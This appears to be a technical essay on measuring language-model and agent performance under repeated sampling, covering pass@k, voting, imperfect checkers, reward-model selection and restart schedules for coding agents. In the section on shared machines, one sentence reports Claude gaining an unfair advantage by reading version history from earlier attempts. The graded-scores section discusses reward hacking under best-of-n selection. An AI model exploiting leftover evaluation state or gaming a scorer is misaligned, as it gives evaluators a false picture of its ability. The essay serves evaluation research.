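Taking 10,000 samples of one problem therefore estimates a benchmark average about as precisely as taking two independent samples. A million attempts by the 8B model, spread over 100 MATH problems, would estimate its average on problems of that kind about as precisely as single attempts at 210 different problems.

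Agent benchmarks show a similar range. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) made up to 64 attempts per question and found values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions for assistants with tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. For a fixed total of 400 attempts, they calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each, if solve rates vary between tasks five times as much as outcomes vary within a task.

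Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high r as a sign of a reliable agent, because the agent then gives consistent results on each task. A high r is a disadvantage for somebody who plans to retry, because a task that failed once will probably fail again. Both readings apply whether or not one attempt influenced another.

The ceiling of 1/r applies only when the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that, for a fixed set of tasks, more attempts can make the average as precise as anyone likes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives important open problems as a case where only the fixed set matters.

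Comparisons between models are another exception. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when an evaluator compares them question by question. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect the difference. Pairing the questions and averaging over many attempts lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Bay and Yearick recommend making about 1/r attempts per task and using the rest of the budget on new tasks. This works well for estimating one model's average, but it would lose much of this gain when comparing two models on a benchmark that can't be enlarged.

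### The same problems in five sessions

Differences in difficulty between tasks are no reason to avoid restarting on one of them. If a task has a solve rate of 0.1, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of including a success. Replacing the twenty with an effective sample size of two would wrongly give 19%. Bay and Yearick introduce repeated attempts as a correlated cluster rather than independent tries, which could lead readers to make this mistake, but they later state that the ceiling doesn't apply to repeated tries on one problem.

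Correlation between attempts that remains after fixing the task would be a real problem for treating them as restarts. Researchers measured it using a published log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If some sessions were better than others, a problem's share of right answers would vary between sessions by more than chance predicts. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, they estimated the within-problem correlation at 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. With that correlation, 256 attempts in one session are equivalent to about 217 independent ones, so treating them as restarts is a good approximation.

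The two kinds of correlation combine as

r = r_between + (1 − r_between) × r_within.

On this log the formula gives 0.402, and measuring the correlation directly gives 0.401. Nearly all of it comes from difficulty.

This test covers only one small model at one temperature, on questions that need no tools. Its result is also an average over all pairs of attempts, which could hide a correlation between consecutive attempts. If each attempt had a correlation of 0.09 with the next one and none with any other, the average over all pairs of 256 attempts would also be 0.0007.

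The way sampling works gives a stronger argument for independence when separate samples come from the same prompt. Wang notes that language models can make independent attempts but people can't, because a person never completely forgets the previous try. Many agents lose this advantage because their software carries notes from one attempt to the next.

### Summaries carried into the next attempt

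When an agent's working memory fills up, its software may ask the model for a summary and restart it with only the task and that summary. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied such summaries on a benchmark of software exploitation tasks, with runs of up to 2,000 turns. In some summaries, the model wrote that a capability the agent had not yet achieved was impossible. In runs with such a summary, the agent later achieved that capability less often, 10.6% against 21.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13.7% against 28.7% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

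This is an association, and Kang and colleagues say that the judgments may result from stalled exploration rather than cause it. The comparison also favours runs without the judgment, because they get credit for achieving the capability at any time, while runs with the judgment get credit only if the agent achieves the capability after calling it impossible. An agent that succeeds early has no reason to make the judgment.

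Their attempted fix gives somewhat better evidence that summaries matter. It has the model list such judgments separately as unproven conclusions, and triggers a new summary when the agent keeps trying to stop. On 21 of the tasks, this raised MiMo's coverage of the benchmark's capabilities from 53.3% to 67.0% with the same limit on turns. Because the fix changes two things, we can't tell how much of the gain came from listing the judgments separately.

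Summaries can also preserve a bad plan. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examines 24 summaries that agents carried into a retry after failing a visual puzzle. Fifteen contained instructions to continue or retest the failed plan, and none contained a different plan.

But memory need not hurt. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested this on 75 real bugs in Python software. GPT-5.4-mini made six separate attempts at each bug. The experimenters then retried each of the 181 failures five times from a clean copy of the code, once without memory and once with each of four records of the failure, including a transcript and a lesson written by the model. Retries without memory fixed 29.8% of the failures. Retries with memory fixed 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points more, depending on the record, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

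The plain retries also show how differences in difficulty between bugs can look like dependence between attempts. The first attempts succeeded about 60% of the time and the retries about 30%, although the retries used the same prompt and carried nothing over. The rate fell because failures, and therefore retries, were mostly on hard bugs. By the formula s × (1 − r), the drop corresponds to an r of about 0.5, which is typical of the benchmarks above.

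Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the harmful case. An attempt consists of several steps that must all succeed, and each step is more likely to fail if the record of a failed attempt is still in the agent's context. Let p₁ be the chance of success on the first attempt and p₂ the chance on every later one. The expected number of attempts is then

1 + (1 − p₁)/p₂

instead of 1/p₁. With 50 steps, an error rate of 2% per step on the first attempt and 4% afterwards, p₁ is 36% and p₂ is 13%. The agent needs 5.9 attempts on average, while simulated restarts based on first attempts would predict 2.7.

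That higher error rate is an assumption of the model, and the point estimates from Ye and colleagues suggest a lower rate instead. In both cases the attempts are not exchangeable, because a second attempt differs systematically from a first. An evaluator who wants the expected runtime of an agent with memory has to record real sequences of retries.

### Shared machines, repeated seeds and changing models

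Attempts can also affect one another through the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several attempts fail together. Leftovers can also help later attempts, as in some internal evaluations where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. An expected runtime calculated from these attempts would be too low for a fresh start, because the successful attempt relied on work that a fresh attempt would have to do itself.

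Repeated random seeds and cached answers are the extreme case of dependence between attempts. If the software returns a stored answer whenever it sees the same prompt, a hundred attempts at that prompt provide only one independent sample. On a task with a solve rate of 0.3, the evaluator has a 70% chance of recording a hundred failures and a 30% chance of recording a hundred successes.

Changes on the provider's side affect whole sessions. Mustahsan and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and timeouts among the sources of variation between runs, and a provider may also update the model. Suppose a task's solve rate is 0.5 in half of all sessions and 0.1 in the rest. Mixing sessions in simulated restarts leads to the same error as mixing tasks. The resulting estimate is 3.3 attempts per success, but someone who keeps retrying within one session needs 6 on average. Attempts within a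 session are exchangeable but independent only given the session.

### Samples made to differ on purpose

Independent samples often repeat one another, and some researchers deliberately make them dependent to avoid this. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a line from 0 to 1 on which every possible answer occupies a stretch as long as its probability. Ordinary sampling amounts to choosing a random point on this line for each sample. The paper's main method instead takes k evenly spaced points and shifts them all by the same random amount, with points that run off the end reappearing at the start. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each sample taken alone is an exact draw from the model, but the samples as a group are more spread out.

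Suppose the solve rate is 0.1 and the right answers occupy one unbroken stretch of the line. Ten independent samples include a right answer 65% of the time. Ten evenly spaced points always hit the stretch exactly once, so pass@10 is 100%. No method that leaves each sample's distribution unchanged can raise pass@k above k times the solve rate, or above 100%. On four kinds of puzzle, Li and colleagues matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples and often came close to this limit. They used models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and answers of at most 280 tokens, so it's unclear how well the method works for long reasoning or agents.

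The intraclass correlation within such a batch can be negative, and is −1/9 in the example with exactly one success in ten. De Finetti's theorem rules out negative values only for sequences that can be extended indefinitely, which a batch of ten evenly spaced points cannot be.

The usual pass@k estimator is invalid for these samples because it averages over all groups of k, and most groups drawn from an evenly spaced batch are not evenly spaced themselves. Li and colleagues average over only the evenly spaced groups. To estimate pass@4 from eight samples, they take every other point, which gives two groups of four. If exactly two points succeed and they are neighbours, each group contains a success and the estimate is 100%. If both successes fall in the same group, the estimate is 50%. The usual estimator depends only on the number of successes, so it gives 79% in both cases.

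In the example with one success in every ten samples, dividing samples by successes gives an expected runtime of 10 samples. This is correct if the model generates the whole batch at once. If it generates the ten samples one at a time in random order and stops at the first success, it needs only 5.5 on average.

### Independent attempts with a bad setup

Even independent attempts can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model would solve a task 40% of the time with working tools, but a misconfigured tool lowers this to 1%. The expected number of attempts needed to solve the task rises from 2.5 to 100. Simulated restarts would correctly estimate 100 for that setup, but an evaluator could mistake this for a limit of the model.

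Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a checker that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After fixes and a switch to less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%. More attempts under the original conditions would have reduced the uncertainty around the original score without correcting these problems.

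Smaller effects are harder to notice. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the agent's computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the setup of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, each built around a published specialist model. The information they gave the agent about the specialist model and how to use it affected results more than the time limit or the size of the agent's own model. About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same setup. Averaging over repeats removes that variance, but it doesn't help an agent that lacks the information it needs.

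Anthropic says that attempts are not independent if they fail because of the same limitation, such as too little memory. It seems more useful to distinguish permanent limitations from temporary ones. If every attempt has too little memory, the shortage is part of the protocol and lowers the solve rate, but the attempts can still be independent given that rate. Attempts on a machine that runs short of memory for one afternoon fail together, and a log that includes them is not an accurate record of how restarts perform on a working machine.

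### A test an evaluator can run

An evaluator can look for dependence before simulating any restarts:

1. Choose tasks with solve rates between roughly 20% and 80%, so that both outcomes are common.
2. Run each task in several sessions, on different days or machines. Start every attempt in a clean environment with a new seed, and save the transcripts in order.
3. For each task, calculate the variance of the number of successes per session. Divide it by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of attempts per session and p is the task's overall solve rate. Independent attempts give a ratio of about 1, and the within-task correlation is roughly (ratio − 1)/(n − 1).
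4. Split each session into consecutive groups of k attempts and count the groups with a success. Compare that share with the usual pass@k estimate, which is the average result of shuffling the attempts. A lower share suggests that successes cluster together.
5. Search the transcripts for identical answers and for signs that the agent found an earlier attempt's work.

Suppose five sessions of 50 attempts at a task produce 10, 15, 12, 25 and 13 successes. The solve rate is 30%, and the variance of the success counts is 34.5, which is 3.3 times the 10.5 expected if attempts were independent. Independent attempts would exceed that ratio in only about one test in a hundred. The estimated correlation between attempts in the same session is 0.047, so 50 attempts in a session give about as much information about the solve rate as 15 independent ones. The session with 25 successes is the obvious one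 to check for a leftover file or a change of model.

The ratio from a single task is noisy, so it's better to average over many tasks. A test with 40 tasks and five sessions of 50 attempts per task can detect a correlation of about 0.005, but it takes 10,000 attempts. If the agent is expensive, the evaluator may only be able to afford ten tasks with four sessions of five attempts each. This smaller test would miss correlations much below 0.13, so clean environments and separate seeds matter more than its result.

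None of these steps can detect a bad setup that affects every session equally. To find one, the evaluator should check that a known correct solution passes, read some of the failed transcripts, and repeat a few tasks with different prompts and tools. Anthropic advises evaluators to be especially suspicious of a task when a frontier model fails all of a hundred attempts at it, because the cause is usually a broken task.

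## Best-of-n when nothing certifies the right answer

An evaluator with an answer key can find, say, that a language model's 40th answer was the first right one, just as COCO uses the function value to detect when an optimiser reached a target. A user without the key can't tell which of the forty answers is right and has no reason to stop at the 40th, so the evaluator's count is not a runtime for that user.

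A user who has no way to certify the right answer has to choose the number of attempts in advance and then pick one answer. This is a fixed-budget measurement, and its result depends on both the model and the rule for picking the answer.

### Majority votes and learned scores

Brown and colleagues used their logs of 10,000 samples per problem to test majority voting (also called self-consistency), best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote that weights each answer by its reward-model score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain among the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

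Bay and Yearick measured the gap on two other sets of problems. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B reached 100% coverage, but voting levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter model reached 88% coverage with 256 samples per problem, while voting reached 45%.

Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to GSM8K problems and found it valid in over 90% of cases, so a good enough judge could have used the reasoning to help identify right answers.

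The accuracy of voting levels off because each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. With enough samples, the vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote is right only about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and about 2% with 101. At least one of the 11 attempts is right 99.6% of the time.

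The same mechanism helps when wrong answers are spread across many different values. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts is nearly always right. In the MATH-500 log, voting was much more accurate than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. For more than half of the problems that voting got right, fewer than half of the model's attempts were correct.

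In that log, the median problem had only about 13 effectively distinct answers among its 256 samples, by a count that gives little weight to rare answers. The vote had nearly settled by 64 samples. Voting would not reach a target of 50% accuracy on this benchmark with any number of samples, although coverage easily exceeds 50%.

### Newer models and agents

Those models are small and date from 2024. Selection has less to gain with stronger models on easy benchmarks. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) measured six models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that pass@32 was on average 14.4 percentage points above pass@1. The difference was smallest for strong models already near the maximum score.

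However, the errors that remain may be harder to outvote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

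Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models got right in fewer than half of their attempts, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 a vote of eight achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single attempt, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Weighting the votes by measures of the model's confidence didn't significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, after correction for multiple tests.

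Voting can lower accuracy on hard science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it did so on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for a small Qwen model and 66% for a small Llama model. These figures ignore the size of each change, so they don't show that overall accuracy fell. Coverage is also a poor guide on this benchmark, because guessing at random among the four options 32 times would give the right answer at least once on 99.99% of questions.

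Frontier models have this problem too. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single call, because the runs often misread a video in the same way. The difference of about one point may be noise, since another single run scored 80.2, but there is no sign that voting helped.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Making four attempts instead of one raised pass@k by about half. Neither voting nor having the agent compare its attempts in pairs and return the winner produced as large a gain.

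The agents also judged each attempt separately, and GPT-5 as an outside judge generally scored lower than the agents judging their own work. This result is harder to interpret because the score is the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts. A judge that accepted everything would score 100%, and a strict judge could score low even if it made fewer mistakes overall. The paired comparisons are better evidence because they select one attempt to return.

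### A checker that accepts some wrong answers

A checker that accepts or rejects each answer gives the user a moment to stop, but it may be the wrong moment. Let p be the solve rate, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt produces an accepted answer with probability

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

The first acceptance therefore comes after 1/s attempts on average, and the accepted answer is right with probability p × t / s.

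Suppose the solve rate is 0.01, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then the probability s that an attempt is accepted is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. The first acceptance takes about 17 attempts on average and is right about 17% of the time. The first right answer takes 100 attempts on average, so an evaluator who counts acceptances as successes would report an expected runtime about a sixth of the true value.

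More attempts do not raise the 17%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of returning a right answer when the user draws n attempts and picks at random from the accepted ones:

(p × t / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the n attempts. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the product approaches the first factor but cannot exceed it.

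| Attempts | At least one right answer | At least one accepted answer | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17% |

With ten attempts, the faulty checker does almost as well as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that, apart from the effect of false rejections, the loss is at most n × f. A test of selection with few attempts can therefore miss a ceiling that matters when n is large.

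A user who eventually discovers that an accepted answer is wrong, perhaps because the program crashes, can resume sampling. That user needs the full 100 attempts on average and will have relied on about five wrong answers along the way. Whether 100 is a fair expected runtime depends on how much damage those wrong answers do.

The share of accepted answers that are right depends on the false-acceptance rate relative to the solve rate. With the same checker, that share is about 95% on a task with a 50% solve rate. On the hard task, cutting the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the share from 17% to 67%.

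In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) consider false rejections less of a problem because the user can generate more answers. That makes up for false rejections if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, false rejections also lower the ceiling on accuracy. If the checker in the example rejected half of the right answers, only 9% of accepted answers would be right.

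Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on programming tasks, using the original HumanEval tests as the checker and the much larger HumanEval+ test set to decide which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

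They also found that solutions accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right, because the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard ones. They model Llama 3.1 8B as solving easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, on 87% of attempts, and hard tasks, the other 42%, on 13% of attempts. The checker accepts every right solution and a quarter of wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a solution accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. That falls to 58% if the first acceptance comes on the second attempt and 42% if it comes on the third, and it approaches 37% as the number of attempts grows.

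If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt can be expected to do more harm than good, even if computation is free. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models when a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good. The right ratio of harm to benefit varies between applications, and they don't estimate it for any real one.

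An evaluator can't assume that f stays the same when the model changes, because Iyengar finds that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. But stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so a passing program from a stronger model can still be more likely to be right.

Adding judges may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, about a third of wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling whenever it increases f by a larger factor than t, which happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

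### Graded scores

Some tasks have no natural line between right and wrong, and a scoring model or simulator scores each attempt. Best-of-n then resembles an optimiser's record of its best result so far. The fixed-budget measure from the first section becomes the expected maximum of n scores, and the fixed-target measure becomes the expected number of attempts needed to exceed a threshold score.

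Let F(t) be the probability that one attempt scores t or less. For scores that can't be negative,

expected maximum of n scores = ∫ (1 − F(t)^n) dt, from t = 0 to infinity,

expected attempts to exceed t = 1 / (1 − F(t)).

The integrand is pass@n with "success" defined as a score above t. The expected maximum therefore combines the pass@n values for every threshold, while the runtime uses only one.

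An evaluator can estimate the expected maximum in the same way as pass@k, by averaging the highest score over all groups of n recorded attempts. If five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, there are ten pairs. The higher score is 9 in four of them, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, so the estimated best-of-2 score is 7.1.

Both measures describe the score, which may be a poor guide to what the user wants. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The outcome depends mostly on the average scores of right and wrong answers when there are few samples, and on which group produces more extremely high scores when there are many.

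Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores for right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Scores for wrong answers have a lower mean, 0, but a larger standard deviation, 1.5.

| Answers drawn | Expected top score | Top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6 | about 46% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | about 21% |

The fixed-budget measure keeps improving while the answers get worse, and the fixed-target measure is misleading in the same way. Exceeding a score of 2 takes 8 attempts on average, and the answer that does so is right 63% of the time. Exceeding 4 takes about 390 attempts, and the answer is right only 26% of the time. Accuracy falls because raising the target selects for the scoring model's mistakes.

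*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that when the reward model is flawed, performance commonly rises and then falls as n grows. The fall isn't inevitable, and in this example accuracy would approach 100% if right answers had the larger spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so an evaluator with some reliably labelled answers can look for the turning point. Without such labels, the evaluator can't detect a decline from the top score, which can keep rising while true quality falls.

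### When a perfect checker can stand in for the user

Evaluators often grade every attempt with an answer key and report pass@n as what a capable user could achieve. This is reasonable when the user has an equally good test and can run it on every attempt, as an attacker can when trying each exploit on a private copy of the target. It is also reasonable when a safety evaluator wants an upper bound.

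Pass@k overstates the user's chance of finding a working answer when tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. Suppose a laboratory generates 50 designs, each with a 10% chance of working, but can test only three. Pass@50 is 99.5%. If the laboratory chooses the three at random, its chance of finding a working design is pass@3, or 27%. With a good way of ranking the designs, its chance would be somewhere in between. For such a user, the number of tests they can run is a better choice of k than the number of samples.

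When users can't test the answers themselves, their success rate is the accuracy of the rule that selects one, so the evaluator should choose a realistic rule beforehand and report its accuracy next to pass@n. The evaluator also needs to grade the selected answers with something better than the checker that selected them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the gaps they found would have been invisible if the original HumanEval tests had both selected and graded the solutions, because every wrong solution the tests accepted would have counted as a success.

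## Restart or continue: coding agents replayed from recorded attempts

A coding agent that has used 20,000 tokens on a bug without fixing it can continue or start again. Simulations of restarts usually treat the stopping point as fixed, but a user can also choose it. Computer scientists have studied this choice for decades in randomised algorithms, and large logs of agent attempts now make it possible to check whether their results also hold for coding agents.

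### Expected runtime as a function of the cap

Let T be the runtime that an attempt would need to succeed if nobody interrupted it (infinite if it would never succeed). Suppose the user stops every attempt at a cap t and starts afresh. Each attempt then costs T or t, whichever is smaller, and succeeds if T is at most t. Dividing the average cost by the solve rate gives

expected total cost = E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t).

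This is COCO's expected runtime with every failure costing exactly t.

Whether a cap reduces expected runtime depends on the distribution of T. With an exponential distribution, the chance of finishing in the next moment is the same however long the attempt has run. If the mean is μ, then E[min(T, t)] = μ(1 − e^(−t/μ)) and P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ). Their ratio is μ for every cap t, so restarting doesn't change the expected runtime.

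Restarting helps when runtimes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few attempts take extremely long. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Its expected runtime is infinite without restarts, but restarting it every second until it finishes reduces that to 100 seconds.

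Restarting hurts when every attempt needs a long start. Suppose an agent must spend s tokens reading the code before it has any chance of success, and the remaining runtime is exponential with mean μ. For any cap above s, the expected total cost is

μ + s / (1 − e^(−(t − s)/μ)),

which is always more than the μ + s of an uninterrupted attempt, because each restart pays for the reading again. The next table compares three invented distributions, all with a mean of 40,000 tokens.

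| Cap on each attempt | Exponential | Heavy tail | 20,000-token start, then exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 22,200 | never succeeds |
| 30,000 | 40,000 | 25,500 | 70,800 |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 28,600 | 43,100 |
| None | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

(In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that an attempt is still running after x tokens is 1/(1 + x/40,000)².)

*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) cites the rule that, for runtimes with a finite mean, restarting helps exactly when the expected remaining time at some point in an unfinished attempt is longer than the expected time of a fresh attempt. Restarting is also sure to help if the median runtime is less than half the mean, because an attempt capped at the median succeeds half the time, so repeating such attempts until one succeeds takes at most twice the median on average.

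Lorenz shows that restarts can still help with log-normal and Pareto runtimes when each run includes a fixed startup time, though the best cap is then later. But the saving can be tiny when log-normal runtimes vary only moderately, and a badly chosen cap can be much worse than having no cap.

### Hoos and Stützle's warnings about averages

A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised algorithm whose answers are always correct but whose runtime varies. A language model with a perfect checker behaves like one. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 1998) argued that researchers should report the whole distribution of runtimes for each problem, because the mean can mislead.

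In one of their examples, an algorithm's runtime has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and the user wants a 99% chance of a solution. If the runtime is exponentially distributed, 460 seconds are enough. A user who doesn't know the distribution needs 1,100 seconds to guarantee that chance from the mean and standard deviation, or 10,000 seconds from the mean alone.

Another example compares two algorithms on the same problem. One finds solutions quickly, but its success probability levels off at about 9%. The other starts more slowly but eventually always succeeds. Their success curves cross at about 120 steps, so an experimenter who stops every run before then will prefer the first, and one who waits much longer will prefer the second. However, restarting the first algorithm every 57 steps makes it about 24% faster than the second, which a comparison at a single cutoff would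 not reveal.

Averaging over problems can also make a cutoff look useful when it isn't. Hoos and Stützle ran an algorithm on 100 logical formulas, looking for values that make each formula true. The runtimes on each formula were roughly exponential, so no cutoff would help on any of them. But averaging the 100 runtime curves produced an apparent optimal cutoff of about 750 steps, because the formulas varied in difficulty and a short cutoff gives priority to the easy ones. Pooling tasks in simulated restarts is the same mistake, and it could easily lead an evaluator to recommend early stopping for an agent that gains nothing from it.

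### Schedules for an unknown runtime

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) proved that a user who knows the runtime distribution can do no better than use one fixed cap for every attempt. Because attempts are independent and the distribution is already known, the user learns nothing from a failure, so the best cap stays the same.

For users who don't know the distribution, they proposed attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in whatever unit the user chooses. After every two attempts of one length, the schedule adds one of twice that length, so it spends about the same total time on each length it has tried. The expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cap by at most a logarithmic factor, and no schedule can guarantee a substantially better result. Ashur and Har-Peled prove that a simpler method also works: picking each cap t at random with probability proportional to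 1/t². They also consider pausing an attempt at its cap and resuming it later, which avoids repeating the work already done.

These guarantees assume that the user can keep running attempts until one succeeds. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested restart schedules on recorded coding attempts with a total budget of 30 calls to the model. The log contained five attempts by each of two models at seven issues in SymPy, an algebra library. On average, one uninterrupted attempt solved 83% of the issues for GPT-5.6 Luna and 69% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luby schedules solved between 46% and 67% for Luna, depending on the unit. They solved none for DeepSeek, because every attempt in the schedule was shorter than its shortest recorded success.

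A fixed cap did little better. Restarting every 16 calls raised Luna's success rate by 2.3 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek's by 42.3, because many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16. Luna's gain came entirely from one unfinished attempt at one issue. After Jain and Vedam added 12 new issues, the rates were 68.2% with the cap and 68.4% without it. Five attempts per issue are too few to tell whether restarting or continuing is better on any particular issue, but the DeepSeek result shows that copying a cap from one model to another is risky.

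### Early signs of failure in 147,002 attempts

A fixed cap stops attempts based only on elapsed time. A monitor that reads the transcript might do better by stopping only the attempts that are going badly. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 147,002 recorded attempts to fix issues in software repositories. The attempts cover four combinations of three models and two agent frameworks, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so attempts at the same issue usually had the same outcome.

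The study trained several predictors on the early part of each attempt. Some counted actions, such as opening files and running tests, and others used the text. One was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same issue. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.50 for guessing.

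In the main setting, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, the predictor based on action counts and the issue description had an AUC of 0.61 across all attempts after 20,000 tokens. Among attempts at the same issue, its AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance, and the small language model's was also 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). By this point, 88% of the attempts still running had run a test and 33% had edited code, so the agents had done more than read files.

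The overall AUC can be misleading. A predictor that used only each issue's solve rate in other attempts had an AUC of 0.97 over all attempts, but by construction it could not distinguish between attempts at the same issue. Some within-issue signal appeared later in the main setting, where the within-issue AUC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of attempts were still running at 60,000.

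*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. A reconstruction of a published early predictor had an AUC of 0.85 across all problems and 0.50 within problems. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also reports near-chance prediction within tasks.

### Replaying a restart under a shared cap

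Srinivasan and colleagues then used the logs to simulate restarts:

1. Follow a recorded attempt to 20,000 tokens.
2. If its predicted chance of success is below a threshold, stop it and draw another recorded attempt at the same issue.
3. Give the replacement only the tokens left under a shared cap. With a cap of 75,000, it must succeed within 55,000.

COCO draws with replacement, whereas this replay excludes the stopped attempt from the draw and allows only one restart. It also keeps issues separate, which avoids the pooling error. The study compared these restarts with letting the attempt continue and with stopping the same share of attempts at random. The table gives solve rates under the 75,000-token cap with the median score as the threshold.

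| Setting | Continue | Restart low scorers | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing also used fewer tokens. In the SWE-agent setting, it averaged 68,100 tokens per starting attempt, compared with 69,930 for restarting low scorers. Continuing used about 237,000 tokens per success, and restarting used about 338,000.

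Srinivasan and colleagues tried 224 combinations of setting, cap, threshold and restart rule. In 216 of them, continuing beat restarting on solve rate or token use and was no worse on the other. Seven others were exact ties at the smallest cap, 30,000 tokens. In the remaining one, restarting raised the solve rate by less than 0.01 percentage points and used 376 more tokens on average.

Because the predictors couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, restarting was almost certain to do worse than continuing. Nearly all attempts were still running at 20,000 tokens, so a continued attempt succeeds about as often as any attempt at that issue succeeds within 75,000 tokens. Its replacement has to succeed within the remaining 55,000. The replacement can have the better chance only if the monitor selects attempts that are worse than average for their issue. This is the long-start case from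 the first table, and the replay mainly adds an estimate of the size of the loss.

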